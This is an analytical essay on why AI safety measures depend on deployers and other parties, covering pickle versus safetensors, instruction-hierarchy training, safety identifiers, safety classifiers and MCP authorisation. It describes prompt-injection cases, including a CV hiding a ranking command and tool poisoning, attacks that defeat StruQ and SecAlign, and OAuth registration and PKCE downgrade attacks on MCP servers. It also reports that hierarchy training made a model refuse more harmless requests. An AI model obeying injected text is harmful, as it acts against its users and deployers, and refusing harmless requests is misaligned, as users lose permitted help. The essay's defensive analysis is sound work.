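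The 21% may be slightly low. Elsewhere in the paper, Kellas and colleagues count 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of 16,661. They also identified formats from file names, a cruder method than reading the files' contents.

Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors. The Transformers library chooses the safetensors copy when it can, so many of those users probably never opened a pickle file. Downloads from pickle-only repositories, at over 400 million a month, better indicate how much people still depended on pickle.

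Kellas and colleagues then estimated how many pickle-only models would work with PyTorch's restricted loader. They took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and could trace which functions the files used in 1,426 of them without running the files. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader doesn't allow. Many of those functions came from major libraries, including Transformers.

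A library can also remove the restriction without its users noticing. Flair, a library for analysing text, has models that need functions outside PyTorch's approved list, so its loading command switches the restriction off. One of these models has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner flags it as suspicious, although Kellas and colleagues reviewed its code and found it harmless. Users who see the warning have to ignore it, give up the model or review the code themselves.

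PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues propose, tries to solve this on the deployer's side alone. It analyses the source code of a library such as Flair, works out which functions that library's models legitimately need, and blocks all others during loading. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, stopped all 84 malicious ones, and added about 2.6% to loading time. Kellas and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work.

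The measurements end before Transformers 5 was released and no more than a few months after PyTorch changed its default, so the shares may be quite different now.

### Why adoption has not closed the old route

The conversion service and the new default in Transformers both reduced the provider's work, but the service still needed the provider to check and accept each conversion. Providers whose old files still worked gained little from doing so. With the new default, providers published safetensors unless they chose another format. The low merge rate is what one would expect if many providers do nothing, though nobody seems to have compared the two remedies on similar projects.

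Deployers had a reason besides safety to want safetensors, because it loads faster. EleutherAI reports that it is around 100 times faster on a CPU, though this figure comes from organisations that were promoting the format. In a discussion quoted by Casey and colleagues, one developer told a sceptic that the format was more about faster loading than precaution.

Bundling a safety measure with a speed gain is useful, for the reasons given earlier, but here the gain encourages deployers only to support safetensors, not to refuse pickle. A deployer gets the faster loading as soon as its software can read safetensors. Refusing pickle as well wouldn't make anything faster, and the deployer would lose access to every model that exists only in pickle.

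How much a deployer loses by refusing unsafe files depends on which files it refuses. Under the 10% threshold from the email example, a deployer could not sensibly refuse all pickle files, since 21% of popular repositories offered nothing else. But it could refuse the files that the restricted loader rejects. If the 15.4% rejection rate holds for all pickle-only repositories, this would affect only about 3% of popular repositories (0.154 × 21%). This helps explain why PyTorch could change its default while so many providers had still not switched.

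When an owner keeps an old pickle-based PyTorch file beside the safetensors copy, a deployer that refuses pickle can still load the model from the safetensors copy. But an attacker could alter the old file, and software that doesn't look for safetensors first may open it. Casey and colleagues advise owners to delete these old files. Doing so would break any older program that reads only the PyTorch file, and would mostly protect people the owner doesn't know.

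## Safeguards that application developers must connect

A provider that releases weights for download cannot see whether anyone still opens pickle files. When a provider hosts the model, it sees every request, but only the application's developer knows which customer typed it or which part came from an outside web page. Safeguards that need this information do little until the developer's code supplies it. Providers also publish filters for harmful content that deployers have to install themselves.

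### Instructions and outside text

A language model receives an application's standing instructions, a customer's question and a web page it has fetched as one stream of text. Without special training, the model may obey a command in any of them, which makes prompt injection possible.

Providers therefore split the stream into types of message. The system message holds the developer's instructions, a user message holds what the end user writes, and a tool output holds material such as search results or file contents. Markers show the model where each message begins, but markers alone don't make it treat the messages differently. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs.

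The researchers trained the model on two kinds of examples. In the first, the instructions were compatible. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts in different messages, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For web pages, OpenAI trained another model to write injections that fooled the original model, then trained the original model to ignore them.

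Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version trained without these examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Explaining the ranking in a system message worked far less well than training, so a deployer can't make up for a provider that hasn't trained its model this way.

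The provider can't do the deployer's part either. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues warn that developers of summarising tools typically put the task and the text in the same message, which exposes the tools to prompt injection. They recommend putting the task in the system message and the text in a user message. Suppose an applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment tool's model to rank it first. If the developer's code pastes the CV into the system message, that line has the same priority as the developer's instructions. The training may make this mistake more harmful, because it trains the model to prioritise whatever the system message contains.

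Wallace and colleagues did not test the same injection in both the right and the wrong message, so one cannot calculate J, the share of protection that disappears whichever party drops out. J is probably less than 1 for the training as a whole, because the trained model resisted jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its safety rules, better than the version without this training, even though the attack text was in the system message.

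### Structured queries and later tests

*StruQ* (Chen et al., 2024) automates part of the developer's job with a front end, a program that takes the instructions and the data separately and puts them into a fixed format. A model retrained to answer queries in that format learns to ignore every instruction in the data, whereas OpenAI's model follows a user's compatible requests. The developer still has to keep the instructions and the data apart until the front end receives them.

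*StruQ* reports that the retrained models resisted many kinds of injections written by people, with little loss of quality, but did less well against injections that a program had optimised to defeat the model. A follow-up, *SecAlign* (2024), trains the model to prefer an answer to the real instruction over an answer to the injected one. Without a defence, optimised injections succeeded 89% and 97% of the time in two tests. SecAlign reduced the success rates of the strongest injections to 1% and 8%.

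Later results were much worse. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested the released StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on more varied tasks and injections. On a scale from 0 to 1, a known automated attack scored above 0.80 against StruQ on both sets of tasks, and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them. This attack needs access to the model's weights, which someone attacking a hosted model would not normally have. Still, deployers should not rely on a defence's first published results. The released models' licence also forbids commercial use, so most companies could not have put them into a product.

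*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 that found the ranking brittle in proprietary models too. These models can give too much weight to a user's request when it conflicts with the system message, though the newest ones may do better. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that providers fix a few ranks during training, a limit that better training on the same message types would not remove. If an agent reads a manager's email, a customer's form and an unknown website, all three arrive as tool outputs, so the developer cannot use message types to rank the manager above the website.

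The correct place for outside text also varies between providers. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI's interfaces have a separate type for tool results, while Anthropic's carry them inside user messages. A web page in an Anthropic user message keeps the lower rank if the developer marks it as a tool result, but gets the user's rank if the developer pastes it in as ordinary text.

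### From system messages to developer messages

OpenAI has also changed a message type that thousands of applications were already using. It introduced developer messages with its o1 reasoning model to make it clearer to the model that these instructions came from the developer. According to OpenAI's API reference, these messages replace system messages for o1 and newer models.

Existing applications did not have to change immediately. In the forum thread *How is Developer Message Better than System Prompt*, a reply from OpenAI explained that its servers convert system messages to developer messages for o1, and do the reverse for the older GPT-4o. The conversion apparently didn't always work, as another participant in the thread posted an error showing that a developer message had been rejected. In *Three flavors of System Messages is a bit too much*, a developer complained that two early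 versions of o1 accepted neither type, although a reply said that OpenAI now converted whichever one an application sent.

OpenAI could automate this change because the old and new types have the same meaning. It can't move a misplaced CV as easily, because nothing in a system message shows which sentences the developer wrote and which came from an applicant.

It is unclear how many applications keep outside text out of their system messages, but a provider could estimate this roughly from its own traffic. A developer's instructions usually change little between requests, so a system message with several thousand new words each time probably contains outside text. Some of these cases would be harmless, such as a company policy that the application looks up for each question, but the provider could at least warn the developer.

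### Telling the provider which user sent a request

Suppose an application has 10,000 users who each send 100 requests a month. The provider runs a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, so the application produces about 1,000 false alarms a month. One user is trying to misuse the model, and the classifier flags 20 of that person's 100 requests. The provider sees about 1,020 flags from the application instead of 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. If it could tell the users apart, it would see one person with 20 flags when the average user has about 0.1.

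Deployers can let the provider do this by sending an end-user identifier with each request, a string that is unique to each person and doesn't change. OpenAI calls this field safety_identifier, and its *Safety best practices* recommends using a hash of the username or email address, or a session ID for someone who hasn't logged in. Identifiers also let a provider notice when one person's requests look innocent separately but suspicious together. OpenAI and Anthropic both let deployers choose whether to send identifiers. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* states that they let the company pinpoint violations more precisely.

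The deployer gains protection from its own users' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly look highly dangerous receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its models with the strongest hacking abilities, says that OpenAI may temporarily cut off the entire organisation if requests lack a user identifier, but may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings, if they include one.

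This reward doesn't depend on what other deployers do, so no deployer has to wait for the others. As a made-up example, suppose a company with a public chatbot faces a 5% chance each year that one customer will get the company's account suspended, at a cost of $100,000. Identifiers that removed that risk would be worth $5,000 a year, well above the $2,000 of an engineer's time they might require. For an internal tool used by 20 employees, with a 0.1% annual chance of losing $10,000, they would be worth only $10 a year. The incentive is therefore strongest where a deployer knows least about its users. It resembles the card networks' liability rule in that the party that hasn't upgraded bears a larger loss when somebody causes harm.

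Deployers still have work to do after they add identifiers. OpenAI asks them to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new account would bring a new identifier. It says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a deployer may have to deal with a customer whom OpenAI blocked by mistake. OpenAI can also still revoke the whole organisation's access after repeated violations.

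### Why developers ignored the earlier field

OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* says the safety identifier replaces an earlier field, `user`, which had the same purpose. Some developers saw little point in `user`. In the forum thread *User body parameter not read when connecting to the chat completions API*, one wrote that the field was more than three years old and that its description mentioned a benefit only to OpenAI.

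Sending the `user` field could even cost an application money. A participant in *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter* explained that OpenAI also used the field to decide which server handled a request. Applications receive a discount when a server can reuse its work on recently processed text. If each user had a separate identifier, their requests could go to different servers and the application could lose the discount. OpenAI later split the field in two, one for routing and one for identifying users.

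In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer with thousands of users decided to send identifiers after getting an account warning and hearing from another participant that identifiers might help. A few forum posts can't show how common these attitudes were, but they fit the adoption condition. The old field had almost no visible benefit for developers and sometimes had a drawback. Separate fields removed that drawback, and the published enforcement terms made the benefit easier to see.

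Intermediaries have reduced the work further. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes an application's requests to several providers. The developer sets one identifier, and the service puts it in the field that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta expects. It treats the old user field as a safety identifier too, so older applications don't have to change. If a developer sends no identifier to OpenRouter, a similar service, OpenRouter can add only one for the whole account. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns that a provider's block on one person can then affect everyone on that account.

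### The privacy objection

An identifier lets the provider connect everything one person does in an application. Someone who asks a health app about a symptom in March and a treatment in May may not want another company to be able to link the two questions.

Providers first suggest hashing to conceal a user's identity. A hash hides an email address from casual view, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A random string, which Vercel suggests as one option, avoids this problem. But it still links the person's requests to one another, and the text of those requests may reveal who the person is.

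The second answer is to limit how long the provider keeps the text. OpenAI's *Your data* states that the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which excludes their content from these logs, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI can presumably still count flags per identifier for these customers, but its ordinary safety systems can't compare this week's request with last week's.

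OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages on identifiers give no figure for how many deployers send them, though either company could easily work this out. The share of public-facing applications that send identifiers would be more informative than the share of requests that include one, because a single huge deployer could account for most of those requests. A provider could also check that the identifiers stay the same from day to day, and compare adoption before and after it announced the reward.

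### Classifiers that the deployer has to run

OpenAI runs its own classifiers on requests to hosted models, so deployers get that protection without doing anything. When a deployer downloads a model, nobody runs classifiers on its requests automatically. Some providers therefore release separate safety classifiers, which are models that label text by whether it breaks a rule. Meta offers the Llama Guard series for use with its Llama models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes and under a licence that allows commercial use, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025).

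Most classifiers learn a fixed set of rules from labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer instead provides a written policy and the text to judge, and the model reasons about whether the text violates the policy. So a games forum and a medical service can use the same classifier with different rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier and can accept slower answers to get an explanation.

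A deployer that uses gpt-oss-safeguard must keep paying to run it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the model can be slow and use a lot of computing power, and that a specially trained classifier may do better on complex risks. OpenAI's own version of the system uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content gets the slower check. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning in some launches. Few small deployers would voluntarily devote that large a share of their computing power to safety.

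Maginative also reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal accuracy test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The test uses several policies, so a deployer can't tell from these figures how often the classifier would be wrong about one simple rule. But the figures do suggest that a deployer should test the classifier on its own policy before relying on it.

Writing that policy is also hard. OpenAI has published ready-made teen safety policies because developers have trouble defining harmful content. Any deployer can use these policies, which saves a little of the work of writing its own.

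Once a provider makes a classifier available, deployers no longer have to wait for the provider to act. If they still don't install it, the reason is probably that much of the benefit goes to others, and assurance that the provider will do its part cannot change that. Large deployers can also build their own classifiers, so they depend less on the provider than small firms that cannot.

It is hard to know how many deployers run these classifiers. OpenAI receives no data from open-weight models running on other companies' machines unless those companies share it. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one person may download a model ten times to test it while a large company downloads it once and uses it on millions of messages. Hosting companies could count the customers who run a classifier alongside an open-weight model, and researchers could survey deployers or inspect public code.

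Software that runs open-weight models could load a classifier by default, just as Transformers came to save files in safetensors by default. But a second model takes up memory and delays every answer, so users would have much more reason to turn it off than they had to avoid safetensors. Hosted providers can reduce this burden. The developer who received OpenAI's warning had not run every input through the company's free moderation service, because this slowed the application. OpenAI now lets developers get moderation scores in the same request that generates the text, which may reduce that delay.

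### Requiring, rewarding and defaulting

A default safeguard can reach many deployers quickly if the provider already has the information the safeguard needs. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an AI agent is interpreting its instructions properly and can halt it. For the models it covers, OpenAI monitors all requests through its newer interface, Responses, by default, but doesn't monitor requests through the older interface, Chat Completions, in this way. A deployer that stays on the older interface therefore misses a safeguard that others receive by default, as does one that stays on an old model version before its retirement. Automatic stopping also works only if the application uses one of three methods that let OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation. The developer also has to write code that responds to a stop, and the agent may already have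 acted by the time the stop arrives.

A provider cannot supply end-user identifiers by default, because only the deployer knows who is using its product. The provider could require an identifier, but it can only check that the field isn't empty. A hurried developer could send the same string for every user, or a new random string with each request, and the provider would learn nothing about individuals. Blocking by identifier discourages both shortcuts. If all users share one string, a block on one of them blocks everyone. A string that changes with each request means that blocks never stop the person responsible, so the violations continue and the deployer may eventually lose its account.

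Requirements work better for settings that the provider can verify. OpenAI makes deployers register the network addresses they will use before sending requests to GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised hacking models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30-day data retention to use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its policies for these models also apply on other companies' cloud platforms, so a customer could not avoid them by using an intermediary.

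The retention requirement put off some enterprise customers, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. In August 2026, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Automated checks look for patterns across requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. In September, Anthropic announced a similar system developed with more than 100 customers. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. For other customers, Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still lists the 30-day retention requirement for models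 such as Fable 5.1.

Both companies were describing their own products, so outsiders would need to test how well the systems detect misuse and protect content. The new arrangements also give deployers another component to connect. To use OpenAI's version without retention, customers must set up the storage themselves and meet further technical conditions.

A provider that wanted to require identifiers could avoid some of this resistance by starting with new customers or its most dangerous models. It would also find it much easier to choose a cut-off than an email user deciding when to refuse unsigned messages, because it can count exactly how many requests the cut-off would reject and see which customers sent them.

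## Authorisation and identification of AI agents

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as booking a meeting, and other software carries them out. The provider of a hosted model sees all the requests made to it, but no single company sees all the requests that agents make to outside services. An outside service needs to check that the account's owner has approved the agent's access (authorisation), and it may also need to check whose agent is calling (identification). Both require compatible software in the agent and the service, often written by organisations that don't know of each other.

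### One protocol for many tools

Developers once had to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and tool. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to replace these connections with a single format. The application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, contains an MCP client. The client connects to an MCP server, a small program that offers tools, such as one for searching a company's documents. The server can run on the user's computer or a remote machine.

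OpenAI began to support the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025, and Bucknall and colleagues cite a count from February 2026 of over 70,000 potential servers. According to MCP's July 2026 release announcement, its main software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build clients and servers, were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Downloads greatly exceed the number of developers because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but use at this scale still makes the protocol hard to change.

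Many security changes to MCP require both the client and the server to change. If a server starts requiring a new kind of credential, it rejects every client that can't supply it, and a client that offers the credential gains nothing if the server ignores it. The developer of the client application is usually a deployer, or a provider that builds products on its own model. The second party is the operator of the MCP server.

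### Optional authorisation and open registration

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required no authorisation, since people mainly used it to connect programs on their own computers. The March 2025 specification added OAuth, a widely used method that lets people give one program access to their account on another service without sharing their password. Developers could still leave their servers open, but those who implemented authorisation under the specification had to use OAuth 2.1.

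With OAuth, the client sends the user's browser to a login service that the MCP server trusts. The user logs in and sees a consent page with the client's name. If the user approves, the login service sends a temporary code to the client's return address. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to later requests.

The login service therefore needs the client's name and return address beforehand. Normally a developer registers an application by hand with each service, but MCP users can connect any client to any server. The March 2025 specification recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client sends its name and return address to the login service and automatically receives an ID.

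An attacker can use the same convenience to register a client under a familiar name, with a return address on the attacker's website, and send a victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim logs in, recognises the name and approves the request, the login service sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can use the tools connected to the victim's account.

### What the 96.6% figure measures

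Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found flaws in dynamic registration on 96.6% of the servers they tested. They started with two search engines for internet-connected machines and confirmed 7,973 live remote MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% (2,428 servers) used OAuth.

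Only 1,118 of the OAuth servers advertised dynamic registration. The researchers excluded duplicates, broken servers, servers behind strict company access controls and a few other unsuitable cases. That left 119 servers, of which 115 had the flaw.

The researchers selected only servers that supported dynamic registration, so the 96.6% figure does not apply to all MCP servers, or even to all that implement authorisation. The 119 servers in the sample make up about 5% of the OAuth servers found, and the 316 excluded for strict access controls may have been better protected than average.

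The figure still counts against dynamic registration itself. On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could anonymously register any return address. The specification had recommended automatic registration and left each server to set its own policy, so such a uniform result probably reflects the method more than careless developers. The attack requires the victim to follow a link and approve access, and the researchers stopped before taking over any real user's account. Their reports to the affected companies led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for this flaw.

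The figure of 40.55% of servers without authentication also needs careful interpretation. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database with over 5,000 records, which its operator had exposed by mistake.

Hosting companies can prevent such mistakes by default. Smithery puts its own login system in front of every server it hosts, so its customers get authentication without deciding to add it, much as customers of large web hosts got HTTPS. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers among those hosted by Smithery, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. The 35% represents only seven servers, so the exact difference means little.

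### Protection that an attacker can leave out

Zhou and colleagues also found a downgrade. OAuth uses a mechanism called PKCE to protect against stolen authorisation codes. The client generates a secret, sends a hash of it with the first request, and later presents the secret to exchange the code for a token. Someone who intercepts only the code cannot exchange it, because they don't have the secret.

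The Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 requires clients to use PKCE and to refuse any login service that doesn't advertise it. But 81 of the 119 tested servers accepted requests without PKCE or with a weaker form. On a server that also failed to check return addresses, an attacker could take a normal login link, remove the PKCE fingerprint and change the return address. Using a client that follows the specification doesn't protect the victim, because the attacker wrote the request. The server's operator can prevent this attack alone by refusing requests without PKCE, but clients that never adopted it could then no longer log in.

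### A web address in place of registration

MCP's maintainers had decided to move away from dynamic registration before the study appeared, for partly different reasons. In *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol*, Carleton (2025) explained that each new installation of an application could create another record, so a login service's database would grow without limit. Anyone can also flood an open registration page with false requests. Carleton added that a login service can't notify a client that its ID has expired without creating another security hole.

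The November 2025 specification made Client ID Metadata Documents the recommended method. The client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes a small file with the application's name and permitted return addresses. The login service fetches the file, checks that it contains the same ID, and accepts only the return addresses it lists. An attacker can't add an address to a well-known application's file without controlling that application's website.

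Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed this change and described the problems it would not solve. An attacker can still publish a file on another website under a misleading name, so the consent page should display the website's domain prominently. A login service can also reject domains it doesn't trust. Neither precaution stops a malicious program already running on the user's computer from posing as a legitimate desktop client and intercepting the authorisation code.

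The new method also requires client developers to host a file. Login services no longer have to maintain a registration database, but they must safely fetch files from addresses that strangers supply. MCP has many more servers than clients, according to Carleton and Parecki, so a small number of client developers could make the new method available for a large share of connections. Parecki and Smith (2026) acknowledge that the method works less well for clients without a stable public address, such as one still being developed on a laptop. Their specification of the method was still an IETF draft in July 2026.

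### Keeping the old method as a fallback

The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) lays out the order in which a client that supports every registration method tries them. The client uses an ID from manual registration if it has one. Otherwise, it uses a metadata document if the login service advertises support, then falls back to dynamic registration, and asks the user for the details only as a last resort.

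Updated and older software can therefore still connect, so neither side has to wait for the other before adding the new method. But a login service that adds metadata documents and leaves open registration running is still exposed to the original attack, because an attacker can use the old registration page even after most legitimate clients have stopped using it.

Operators differ on whether to keep dynamic registration once they support metadata documents. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* is a plan to support metadata documents and keep dynamic registration for existing clients. Scalekit (2026), which sells login services for MCP servers, also supports both. The developers of one server, altinity-mcp, deleted the old registration page when they added metadata documents, according to a change description on Coveralls. These examples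 don't show how many servers have made each choice.

An operator can restrict registration without closing it. Zhou and colleagues recommend that login services keep a list of permitted return addresses and reject registrations that use others. This stops the simplest form of the attack without any change to clients whose addresses are listed, but it shuts out unfamiliar web-based clients, the group that open registration was supposed to serve. The server's operator can thus achieve much of the security gain alone, and metadata documents mainly allow it to keep that gain while still accepting unfamiliar clients.

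### A deprecation date, but no automatic cut-off

The Model Context Protocol formally deprecated dynamic registration on 28 July 2026. According to the protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the earliest it can be removed is in the first version of the specification released on or after 28 July 2027. It remains permitted until it is removed, but new software should not adopt it.

The twelve months come from a new policy, *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026). Before it, developers had no way to know how long a deprecated feature would last. Large companies that use MCP had described indefinite support for past versions as "corrosive tech debt". The policy also requires the main SDKs to mark deprecated features and recommends that they warn developers whose programs use one.

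The maintainers have to decide on removal when they prepare a release, and they may wait longer. They can shorten the period to ninety days for an active security risk that nobody can mitigate while the feature remains. Dynamic registration has published vulnerabilities, but it probably doesn't qualify because operators can already restrict return addresses.

Servers already running will keep accepting registrations through the old method until their operators change them, even if the method is removed from the specification. SDKs may also continue to support older versions of the specification. MCP's maintainers control the specification and the official SDKs, but they don't control the network as the ARPANET's managers did. The method will go out of use at different times, as popular clients stop offering it or individual servers stop accepting it.

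### The dispute over starting local servers

Another proposed change to MCP would have required much more coordination. When an MCP server runs on the user's own computer, the application has to start it using a command stored in the application's settings. The official SDKs pass this command to the operating system without checking it.

In April 2026, the security company OX Security warned that an attacker who could influence these settings could run any program on the computer. Bucknall and colleagues describe one proposed solution, in which each server would come with a manifest, a file that describes it, and clients would start only servers they had verified. Anthropic replied that the reported problem was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the settings are trustworthy. It placed responsibility for safeguards on the developer of the host application, and an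 update to MCP's security policy clarified this position.

Anthropic's position has a sound technical basis. The settings exist to start programs, and the SDK can't determine from a command whether the user wanted to run it. The application's developer knows where the settings came from and can add a prompt for the user's approval before anything new runs. This safeguard works as soon as one application adds it, even if no server has changed.

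OX Security's concern is also reasonable, because the assumption that settings are trustworthy can fail in many applications at once. For example, an application might import settings from a downloaded project and run a command its user never saw. If every developer has to prevent this separately, some will get it wrong, whereas a check in the official SDKs would reach every application that updates them.

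The manifest requirement would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server authors would have had to publish manifests, and client developers would have had to enforce them. An intermediate step would be to accept manifests alongside ordinary commands and warn users about servers without one. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that servers publish signed documents for applications to check before connecting. Since public servers do not yet publish any, applications would initially rely on manifests signed locally. A company could then control which servers its own staff use without waiting for the servers' authors.

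### Signing requests to ordinary websites

MCP helps only where a service's operator has set up a server for agents. Many agents use ordinary websites through a browser, as a person would. A website can try to recognise them from the user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser or bot, but anyone can copy that text. Some bot operators also publish the network addresses their bots use, but this method works less well when the agent runs on a customer's laptop.

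HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, lets the sender of a web request sign chosen parts of it. An IETF working group is developing Web Bot Auth, which applies these signatures to requests from bots and agents. The agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching secret key. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, uses the public key to check the signature. *terms.txt* (2026) cites the group's core document as an initial draft, so the details may change.

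A valid signature shows which operator's key signed the request, but not whether the agent will behave well or which person sent it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature doesn't establish that an AI model is making the decisions.

### Why a site gains little while most agents are unsigned

Websites face a harder version of the email problem described earlier. A website cannot refuse all unsigned requests, even if every honest agent signs its requests, because people's browsers do not sign theirs. It has to combine signatures with software that estimates which visits are automated.

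Suppose a site receives 1,000 visits: 800 from people, 150 from useful agents and 50 from harmful bots. Its software flags 90% of automated visits and 1% of visits by people. If no agents sign their requests, blocking every flagged visit stops 45 visits from harmful bots, but also 135 from useful agents and 8 from people.

Now let the site exempt agents with a signature from an operator it trusts, and let s be the share of useful agents that have one. Blocking turns away 135(1 − s) + 8 welcome visitors. If a lost visitor costs as much as a blocked bot saves, blocking is worthwhile when

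135(1 − s) + 8 < 45, which means s > 0.73.

Sites therefore have little reason to block unsigned agents until almost three-quarters of useful agents sign. Developers gain little from signing until sites block unsigned agents.

Signing can even make a developer worse off. A shop that wants no AI agents can block signed ones with certainty, while an unsigned agent that resembles an ordinary browser may get through. In Ozment and Schechter's model, adoption by others never reduces a user's benefit. That assumption fails if sites use signatures to exclude agents, because each additional site that checks signatures may give developers another reason not to sign.

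Signing requests also has a narrower use that works sooner. If a site knows that a particular company's agent always signs its requests, it can reject unsigned requests that claim to come from that agent. This stops impersonators from using the company's name, although they can pose as human visitors instead.

### Who signs, and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that, of 30 agent products, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. Six products used browser-like names and home or local network connections, which made them look like human visitors, and Browser Use advertised its ability to get past anti-bot systems. The index counts products, so it doesn't measure what share of agent traffic is signed, and one popular agent that signs could account for a large share. The index was published in February 2026, and other agents may have begun signing since.

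Intermediaries do much of the work of checking agents' identities. Cloudflare has one programme for registered bots and another, Signed agents, for agents that authenticate themselves cryptographically. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that bot-detection companies have begun to implement Web Bot Auth. A site that already uses one of these companies may not need to write any code to verify signatures, so agent developers are more likely than websites to be holding back adoption. *FP-Agent* describes voluntary identification as ineffective when agents don't identify themselves.

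Websites can identify agents without their developers' cooperation by using fingerprinting, which recognises software from its behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a test site that recorded features such as the timing of requests and the way visitors interacted with pages. A simple classifier distinguished six types of agents from one another, from people and from traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. The experiment used known agents on a site built for the purpose, so accuracy would probably be lower among millions of unfamiliar visitors. Developers can also hide an agent by changing how it behaves, so fingerprinting is most useful against software that makes no effort to hide. Forging a signature, by contrast, would require stealing the operator's secret key.

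The most informative measurements would be the share of agent requests with a valid signature and the share of sites that treat signed requests differently. Cloudflare and similar companies could estimate both from their own traffic, though the first estimate has to count requests from agents that try to avoid detection.

### Does waiting make MCP harder to repair?

Bucknall and colleagues warn that MCP could build up a security deficit like the internet's, because security becomes harder to add as a protocol spreads. MCP still supports dynamic registration, which they see as a sign that the need to keep old software working has already shaped the protocol.

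MCP's history gives this argument some support. The maintainers added message batching in March 2025 and removed it in June, with no deprecation period. Since July 2026, removing a feature normally takes at least a year. Longer notice helps developers who depend on MCP, but it also means that insecure features will survive longer as their number grows.

Evidence also suggests that MCP is still easier to change than the older internet protocols. Its July 2026 release removed the opening exchange between client and server and changed how they keep track of a conversation, which forced many developers to rewrite code. The four main SDKs supported the new version on the day of its release. A small group of maintainers has the final say over the specification, so it can act faster than the internet's more open standards bodies. Bucknall and colleagues worry that this concentration of power would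 lack legitimacy if MCP became essential infrastructure.

The paper draws only a limited comparison between AI agent protocols and the early internet. It did not measure a security deficit in MCP and claims only that the conditions for one exist. Companies built AI agent protocols in months, mostly with private money, while the early internet developed over decades with public funding.

They also stress that many of the weaknesses are in the models. In tool poisoning, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, and the model follows them even though the client is properly authorised. Keeping instructions separate from outside text addresses this problem, but better credentials do not. Providers update their models every few months, which can add or remove weaknesses without any change to the servers. These problems therefore need not become harder to fix as MCP spreads.

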